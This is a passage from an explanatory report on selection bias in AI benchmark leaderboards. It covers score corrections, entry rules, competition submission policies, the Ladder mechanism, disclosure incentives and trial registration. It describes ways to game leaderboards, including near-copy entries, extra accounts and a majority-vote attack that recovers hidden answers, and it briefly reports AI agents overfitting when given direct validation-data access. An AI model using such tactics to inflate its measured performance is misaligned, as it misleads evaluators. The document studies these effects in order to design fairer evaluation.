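Here, repeated sample splitting estimates the average overstatement from 200 random splits, scales it down to the full number of tasks, and subtracts it from the winner's full score. It removed almost all the bias, but its corrections varied more between leaderboards than RULER's, so its typical error was slightly larger. Shrinkage subtracted only about 0.3 points, probably because the many weak entries made the spread of ability look large.

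Even the best method left a typical error of about 1.5 points. A correction can remove the average effect of selecting the winner, but not the effect of a particular winner's good or bad luck. The simulation also came from the team that proposed RULER and covers only one kind of leaderboard, although the held-out check on real results supports the same conclusion.

### Scoring a search instead of one winner

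RULER corrects the scores of a fixed list of entries. Zhang and colleagues address automated prompt search with SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split EvaluatioN), which starts after the search has finished and left a shortlist of prompts.

The first step is to freeze the shortlist so that nobody can add or revise a prompt after seeing more results. The evaluation then uses questions that the search program never used. SIREN randomly splits these into two parts, scores every prompt on the first part, and gives more weight to prompts with higher scores. It then applies those weights to the prompts' scores on the second part. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used equal parts, repeated the process with ten random splits, and averaged the results.

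Suppose three prompts score 30%, 32% and 35% on the first part. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. At a temperature of 1, the value used in the main experiments, the weights are 33%, 33% and 34%, which is almost a random choice. At 0.01, they are 1%, 5% and 95% (rounded), so the result comes almost entirely from the best prompt.

SIREN reports the expected score of a procedure that scores a given shortlist of prompts on some of the questions, uses given weights to choose one, and applies it to new questions. This can't be the score of one winning prompt, because each split of the questions may favour a different prompt and the weights spread the choice further. The procedure's score is more useful to a team that will tune prompts again for its next model, but a customer who will receive one particular prompt needs that prompt's score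 on fresh questions.

A full evaluation for such a team would estimate how well a search with a given budget performs on average, accounting for luck in the search itself. SIREN leaves out that luck because it treats the shortlist as given. If the search happened to find unusually good prompts, the result will be high, and another run of the same search might do worse.

Zhang and colleagues use soft weights instead of always choosing the top prompt because this makes the uncertainty easier to calculate. When two prompts are close, a few questions can change which one scores higher, and the usual formulas don't account for the variation this causes. In simulations with two prompts, their 95% intervals for the top-prompt rule contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time. With soft weights, the figure stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%. But if a team intends to use its best prompt and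 the prompts differ much, soft weights with a temperature of 1 understate the expected result.

Repeating the split also recovers some precision. In a simulation with 500 questions, using five splits instead of one made the interval 22% narrower. Going from five to ten narrowed it by only another 4%, because every split uses the same questions.

The simulation that gave one system up to 50 equally good prompts and its rival three shows SIREN's main benefit. SIREN's average error for the system with more prompts was at most 0.3 points, while the highest score from 50 prompts was 4 points too high. SIREN's intervals for the two systems overlapped in every trial, so there was never a false winner. But declaring a winner only when the intervals don't overlap is a stricter test than comparing two scores, and overlapping intervals don't prove that two systems are equally good.

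### What the corrections leave in

RULER's mathematical guarantee assumes that entries fall into groups with exactly equal true scores and clear gaps between the groups. Xu and colleagues call this an idealisation. Real systems differ slightly, and when those differences are about as large as the sampling error, the correction can leave some bias or overcorrect.

They illustrate this with two simulated models on 500 tasks. When the true gap was half a point, the winner's score was 1.23 points too high on average, and the correction reduced this to 0.22. When the gap was 10 points, the better model nearly always won and the true bias was below 0.01 points, but RULER still subtracted 0.18. This small error grew to about 0.8 points when each draw had only 41 tasks.

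There is no established rule for the number of tasks to draw. On Verified, the correction for first place is 1.12 points with draws of 268 tasks and 1.91 with draws of 12. Xu and colleagues' simulations suggest that a wide range of sizes is about equally accurate when models are closely matched, so neither correction is clearly better supported. On all 14 benchmarks, their standard size gave the smallest correction of the six they tried.

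The tiers also depend on how the tasks are assumed to be related. When Xu and colleagues let tasks from the same code repository vary together, the correction on Verified changed little, from 0.90 to 1.16 points, but the leading tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. They treat this as a stress test because there are only 12 repositories, but it still makes the size of the leading tier much less certain than the correction.

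Neither method can detect *contamination*, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions during training. A contaminated model gets the questions right in every draw and on both sides of every split, so its advantage looks like ability. The methods also can't detect skill that helps only on one type of test. Similarly, if a developer tunes each new version on the leaderboard's own tasks, resampling those tasks can't show how the system would do on others.

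The corrections also don't account for selective reporting, because they use only the entries in the table. If a developer privately tests ten equally good systems and submits only the highest-scoring one, its score already includes the luck of that selection. RULER gives it the same correction as if the developer had made a single attempt. If the other nine were on the board, they would win some of the draws and the correction would be larger.

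## Entry rules and the behaviour they reward

Instead of correcting scores afterwards, organisers can choose entry rules that leave developers less to gain from selective entry.

### Two developers under seven rules

Suppose developer A enters ten systems, each with a true score of 70, and developer B enters one system with a true score of 71. Every measured score has a standard error of 2 points, and the errors are independent. Ten entries is realistic, as *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries in the 2025 abstract-reasoning contest, or about ten each.

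B has the better system, so a good rule should usually put B first.

| Rule | A's expected score | B's expected score | Expected lead | Chance that B ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 73.1 | 71 | A by 2.1 | 19% |
| Latest entry | 70 | 71 | B by 1 | 64% |
| Average of all entries | 70 | 71 | B by 1 | 68% |
| Nominated entry with a fresh retest | 70 | 71 | B by 1 | 64% |
| Best entry, at most three attempts | 71.7 | 71 | A by 0.7 | 39% |
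| Best entry, every result published | 73.1 | 71 | A by 2.1 | 19% |
| Best entry, fixed task set | 73.1 | 71 | A by 2.1 | 19% |

A cap has to be very tight to work alone. Even with two attempts, A's expected best is 71.1, slightly above B's score.

The figure for the latest-entry rule assumes that A always submits all ten systems. If A sees each score and may stop after any of them, it does best by stopping early only for a high score and accepting lower scores as its attempts run out. Its expected final score is then 72.6, a lead of 1.6. On a fixed set of questions, A can do even better by resubmitting its highest-scoring system at the end. If that system gives the same answers each time, the latest-entry rule then has the same effect as the best-entry rule.

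Publishing every result lets readers see A's other nine scores and work out the average, but it doesn't change the order of a board that ranks developers by their best entry. A fixed task set stops A from skipping tasks where it is weak. It doesn't limit the number of attempts, but A gains less from extra attempts when they all use the same questions. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, A's expected lead falls from 2.1 points to 1.2.

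The average and the fresh retest seem to work equally well here only because A's systems all have the same true score. Suppose instead that their true scores vary around 70 with a standard deviation of 2. The system with A's highest observed score then has an expected true score of 72.2. A retest would usually rank it ahead of B, which is the right order for a customer who will get that system. The average would still put A at 70, because it includes nine other systems that A may never release.

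An average therefore discourages developers from entering experimental systems, much as football's old ranking discouraged teams from playing friendlies. A retest doesn't have this drawback, but it must be long enough. With four times as many questions, the standard error falls to 1 point and B's chance of ranking first in the original example rises from 64% to 76%.

### Ways around each rule

| Rule | Evasion it invites | Possible remedy |
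|---|---|---|
| Best entry | Enter many near-copies | Rank by a fresh retest |
| Latest entry | Stop after a lucky score or resubmit an old winner | Use new questions for the final score |
| Average of all entries | Test elsewhere first, avoid hard tasks, or enter risky systems under another name | Fix the tasks and check who owns each account |
| Nominated entry with a fresh retest | Ask for another retest after a bad one | Allow one retest per release and publish it |
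| Cap on attempts | Open extra accounts | Apply the cap to the whole organisation |
| Publication of every result | Run the same test privately first | Keep the questions secret |
| Fixed task set | Tune for those tasks, or enter a different board | Replace the tasks regularly |

Some extra entries are useful to readers. Hays and colleagues note that a developer may enter a model that has no chance of ranking first overall because it could lead a narrower board, such as one for open-weight models. A strict cap on entries per developer could exclude that model, even though someone looking for an open-weight model would want its score.

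A fixed task set also influences which skills developers invest in. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites theoretical work by Donahue and Raghavan, who found that ranking by ordinary win rate can encourage developers to build similar products. Some weighted versions can encourage them to specialise instead. A ranking rule can therefore reduce the variety of models even if it measures everyone equally well.

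### Which submissions count in competitions

Machine learning competitions have to settle these questions because they award prizes. Many divide the hidden test data in two. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows entrants' scores on one part. The organisers base the final ranking, the private leaderboard, on the other part.

On Kaggle, the best-known platform, entrants have typically nominated two final submissions. If an entrant doesn't choose, the two with the best public scores are used, according to Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks*. Zindi, another competition platform, has the same arrangement, according to its *Full rules, competitions terms, and submission guidelines*. The rules of a Kaggle contest sponsored by the trading firm Optiver allowed five entries a day and two final submissions. They also stopped teams from merging if their combined entries exceeded what one team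 could have made by then. PokéAgent's *Official Competition Rules* (2025) allowed five attempts a day but only one final submission.

If a developer nominates two submissions and only the better one counts, a small best-of-k effect remains. In the two-developer example, A's expected score would again be 71.1, almost level with B's.

DrivenData's competitions have instead counted each entrant's best score on the leaderboard that determines prizes. Its staff told aiva00 in *How to pick which submission is used as the final one* that this selection is automatic. The rule is best-of-k on the final test data. In *Submission, which submission do you take as a final score*, kuddai concluded that making more submissions is an advantage. Another contestant on DrivenData's forum described how to exploit the rule when the task is to predict a number. An entrant who predicts x can also submit x + 1,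 x + 2, x − 1 and x − 2, and one of them will do well if the test values turn out high or low.

In reply to similar criticism, DrivenData said that limits on submissions stop anyone from winning through sheer numbers. It also restricts each participant to one account, according to its *Code submission format* page. These rules limit the advantage of entering repeatedly, but someone who uses the full allowance is still better placed than someone who enters once.

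Some entrants want more submissions to count. After a Zindi contest in March 2026, okonp07 (2026) argued in *A Case for Evaluating All Submissions Against Private Data* that the two-submission limit was unfair because public scores had been a poor guide to private ones. The complaint is reasonable, since an entrant can pick the wrong two. Scoring every submission would remove that risk, but it would also give an advantage to whoever submitted most. *ANNOUNCEMENT* explains that the organisers of a competition hosted on Hugging Face dropped a plan to let entrants see their private scores before choosing a final system, because it would have favoured people with many diverse entries.

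The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, on the platform AIcrowd, comes closest to combining a nominated entry with a fresh retest. Entrants write programs that make estimates about randomly generated neural networks with limited computation. In the first phase, the organisers scored each program on 50 public networks and 50 private ones. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out a submission that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. This pattern was very unlikely to be chance, and suggested that the submission's makers had fitted it to the public networks.

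The organisers replied that public scores would not decide the prizes. Each team could nominate two submissions, and the organisers would run them on enough newly generated networks to separate close competitors. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 submission selection & Phase 2 Launch date* (2026) advised teams to choose the programs they expected to generalise, not those with the best public scores. New networks take almost no work to generate, but a benchmark like SWE-bench would need people to find and check new software issues for each retest.

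The challenge also limited how many submissions each team could make per day. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced a cut in that limit from 50 to 10, which still allowed a team about 610 submissions over the second phase's 61 days. A limit this loose slows repeated testing but wouldn't make a best-entry rule fair.

### Learning the answers from the scores

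Keeping a test's answers secret doesn't fully protect it if entrants can submit repeatedly, because each score reveals something about the answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack that requires no skill at the task.

1. Submit several hundred sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

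Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance, and a majority vote combines these small advantages. After 400 random submissions, the combined answers would score about 57%, compared with about 52% for the best single submission. On new questions, the combined answers would still score 50%, because the attacker has learned nothing about the subject.

An honest developer who keeps every change that raises the score gets a weaker version of the same effect.

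Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a step size that the organisers choose.

1. Calculate its score on the hidden test.
2. If the score exceeds the last reported score by more than one step, round it to the nearest step and report it.
3. Otherwise, report the old score again.

Suppose the step is 1 point and an entrant's submissions score 74.3, 74.8 and 75.6. The entrant sees 74, 74 and 76, and can't tell from the second 74 whether the new system was slightly better or much worse than the first.

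With 1-point steps, the reported score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions the entrant makes. All the other replies repeat the last score. This limits how many different sequences of replies an entrant could see, and therefore how many systems the entrant could build in response. Blum and Hardt use that limit to bound the chance that any of those systems has a misleading score.

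Their measure of success is that the reported score should always be close to the best true score among the systems submitted so far. For k submissions and n questions, they prove that the error grows no faster than

( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

up to a constant factor. When the board reports every score almost exactly, the attack above produces an error that grows with √(k/n). For large k this is much worse, because a logarithm grows far more slowly than a square root.

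At a realistic size of 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the guarantee is loose, ensuring with 95% probability only that the error is below about 22 points. The Ladder did much better in the paper's experiments, which attacked it with a version of the majority vote adapted to its replies. The error was no larger than luck alone would be expected to produce in the best of that many random submissions. The Ladder therefore removes most of the luck that builds up through feedback, but not the ordinary luck in the best of k attempts. Developer A would still have an advantage over B, though a smaller one than under a plain best-entry rule.

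Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step size automatically. A new submission must beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them, calculated question by question. If only one of the two systems is right on 10% of 4,000 questions, the new system has to gain about half a percentage point, or 20 questions. They tried this version on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest, and the ranking hardly changed. A few entrants in the top ten swapped places, but the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

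The method assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for the method's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Someone with ten accounts can collect ten separate sequences of replies.

Reporting several scores per submission also weakens the protection. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) tested an attack on boards that withhold any result an earlier submission has beaten. On data from the Open LLM benchmark, the winner's score was up to 3.5 points too high in nine out of ten trials when the board revealed only new records in the overall score. When it also revealed scores on separate tasks, the figure was 11.9 points. The attack used 32,768 submissions, which would take 18 years at Kaggle's limit of five a day. A program could make them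 much faster on a board without a cap.

### Little overfitting on Kaggle

In practice, luck often hasn't inflated scores in this way, though it could. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Entrants could see their public scores throughout and adapt to them, but private scores stayed hidden until the end. If entrants had fitted their systems to the public questions, public scores should have been higher than private ones.

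In most competitions, the two scores were close. Roelofs and colleagues looked in most detail at 34 competitions scored by accuracy. The average difference was within 2 percentage points in most of them, and was about as likely to be positive as negative. Five competitions had larger gaps, but they had small test sets, data from very few people, or public and private questions that differed in kind.

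The best submissions should show the most overfitting, because their makers have adapted them most. Among the top 10% in one contest to predict insurance purchases, public scores were about a point higher than private scores. In another large contest, private scores were higher. Statistical tests found more unusual gaps between the two scores among top submissions than among first attempts, so some adaptation probably occurred, but the effect was small.

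This is good evidence that some reused tests are still useful, but weaker evidence that entry rules are unnecessary. Kaggle limited the number of submissions and awarded prizes on private scores, so entrants had reason to avoid overfitting. An AI developer that announces a public benchmark score has no such reason. The Kaggle tests were also large. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, while SWE-bench Verified has 500.

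The study also predates automated research by language models. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tested AI agents that repeatedly improved machine learning systems using scores on validation data. A second agent could largely reproduce the improvements from a 32-token description, without seeing that data. A description that short can't contain much detail about individual test answers, which suggests the first agent had found methods that work generally. Agents also did at least as well with a version of the Ladder that showed them only whether they had improved. But the same agents could overfit when they had direct access to the validation data, so their behaviour depends partly on what the organisers let them see.

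### Why silence doesn't always count against a developer

Even without rules, readers could in principle get developers to publish by treating missing results as a bad sign. Suppose five developers have true scores of 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 on a benchmark, and each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If all five stay silent, readers expect 70 from each, so the developers with 75 and 80 publish. Readers then expect 65 from the remaining three, so the developer with 70 publishes. That lowers the expectation for the last two to 62.5, so the developer with 65 publishes too. Only the lowest score stays hidden, and readers can work out what it is.

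Economists call this *unravelling*. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) traces the result to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. In the 2021 model, too, a researcher who can't commit to withholding data ends up disclosing all of it.

The argument weakens if readers don't know whether a developer ran the test. Suppose each developer had an even chance of running it, whatever its true score. A silent developer might have a bad result or no result, so readers can't assume the worst. Readers' best guess at a silent developer's score is then 67.9, so developers with scores of 60 and 65 do better by staying silent, and the weakest gains almost 8 points in readers' estimation.

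A similar problem arises when readers don't know how many attempts each entrant made. If they suspect A of picking its best score, they have to mark down B's too, because B's record of one run can't prove that it made no others.

Readers currently have little information with which to question reported scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time. The project combines published records into a standard format, which makes missing details easier to see, but those records can't show how many attempts a developer kept private.

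### When a selected score is more informative

Readers who know the number of attempts can learn more from the best score than from a single random one. Di Tillio and colleagues prove this for normally distributed errors. The best of ten scores is too high on average, but it varies less than a single score. In the two-developer example, the standard deviation is 2 points for a single score and about 1.2 for the best of A's ten. A reader who knows that A made ten attempts can subtract 3.1 points from A's best score and get a more precise estimate of A's true score than of B's. That estimate is about as precise as a single score from a test with three times as many questions.

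The result depends on the upper tail of the errors. Normally distributed errors have few extreme values, so the highest of several scores varies less than a single score, and selection makes the evidence more informative. Exponentially distributed errors have a heavier upper tail, so the highest score varies more than a single one and selection makes the evidence less informative. Di Tillio and colleagues show that selection makes no difference under the Gumbel distribution, which lies between these two cases.

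Even with normal errors, publishing all ten scores would be better, because their average has a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. A developer that publishes only its best score should at least state the number of attempts. Otherwise, readers don't know how much to subtract.

### Registration of clinical trials

A public register can show how many tests developers have run if they have to record each one beforehand. Medicine adopted a similar system after researchers realised how much freedom they had to choose which results to emphasise. Since about 2000, researchers running large trials in the United States have registered them on ClinicalTrials.gov in advance and named the main outcome they will measure.

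*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered in advance | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
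| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Of the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Without registration, their researchers might have presented that measure as the main result. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't specify a main outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that the comparison can't prove registration caused the fall. No trial in the first group registered in advance and every trial in the second did, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference. They found no increase in comparisons against existing drugs, where a benefit is harder to show than against a placebo. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the NHLBI had become more closely involved in designing trials.

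Very large trials often fail to show a benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 of them across medicine, and 33 (about 28%) found a significant benefit from the treatment. That is well above the 8% in Kaplan and Irvin's later group, but far below the 57% in their earlier group.

Registration would be harder to enforce for AI benchmarks than for clinical trials. A trial needs patients, hospitals and years of work, so a company can't easily run one in secret and register it afterwards. A developer can privately run a public benchmark overnight, then register a test that it already expects to pass. Medical journals could also refuse to publish unregistered trials, whereas AI developers publish their own announcements. Registration is more practical when the organisers keep the questions secret and run every test themselves, because their server can record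 each attempt.

### The case for private testing

A rule that makes every attempt public has drawbacks too. Developers need feedback before release, and their own tests may not show how a model will do with a wide range of users. If each early version got a public score, developers might avoid unusual designs or reveal their plans to rivals. Arena deals with both concerns by reporting tests of unreleased models privately.

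Forced publication could also push developers to test elsewhere. A developer could hire its own raters or build a copy of the benchmark, then submit only the version it expects to score highest. Its published score would depend less on luck, because it wouldn't have used the board's votes or questions to choose that version. But the organisers would no longer know how many versions it had tried, and smaller developers that couldn't afford private raters would lose a source of feedback.

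How likely this is depends on how easily a developer can replace the board. Anyone can run SWE-bench's public tasks themselves, so a rule that covers only official submissions would miss most attempts. Arena's large pool of voters is harder to copy, which gives Arena more power to set conditions. ARC Prize uses similar power in its 2026 contest by requiring entrants to release their solutions as open source before they receive official private scores, so they can't use those scores to decide whether to publish.

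Di Tillio and colleagues give an economic reason to tolerate some private selection. If errors are normally distributed and private tests are cheap, a reader can gain by committing to read only a fixed number of results. The developer then pays for the extra tests, and the reader benefits because selected results are more informative. This works only if readers can predict how many tests the developer will run.

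Organisers could keep private feedback but remove most of its effect on the ranking by publishing the number of versions each developer tested and ranking the released model only on votes or questions that were not used to choose it. A would still learn which of its ten systems to release, and B would no longer lose to a lucky score. But developers could still use the private tests to tune a model for that board's voters or questions.
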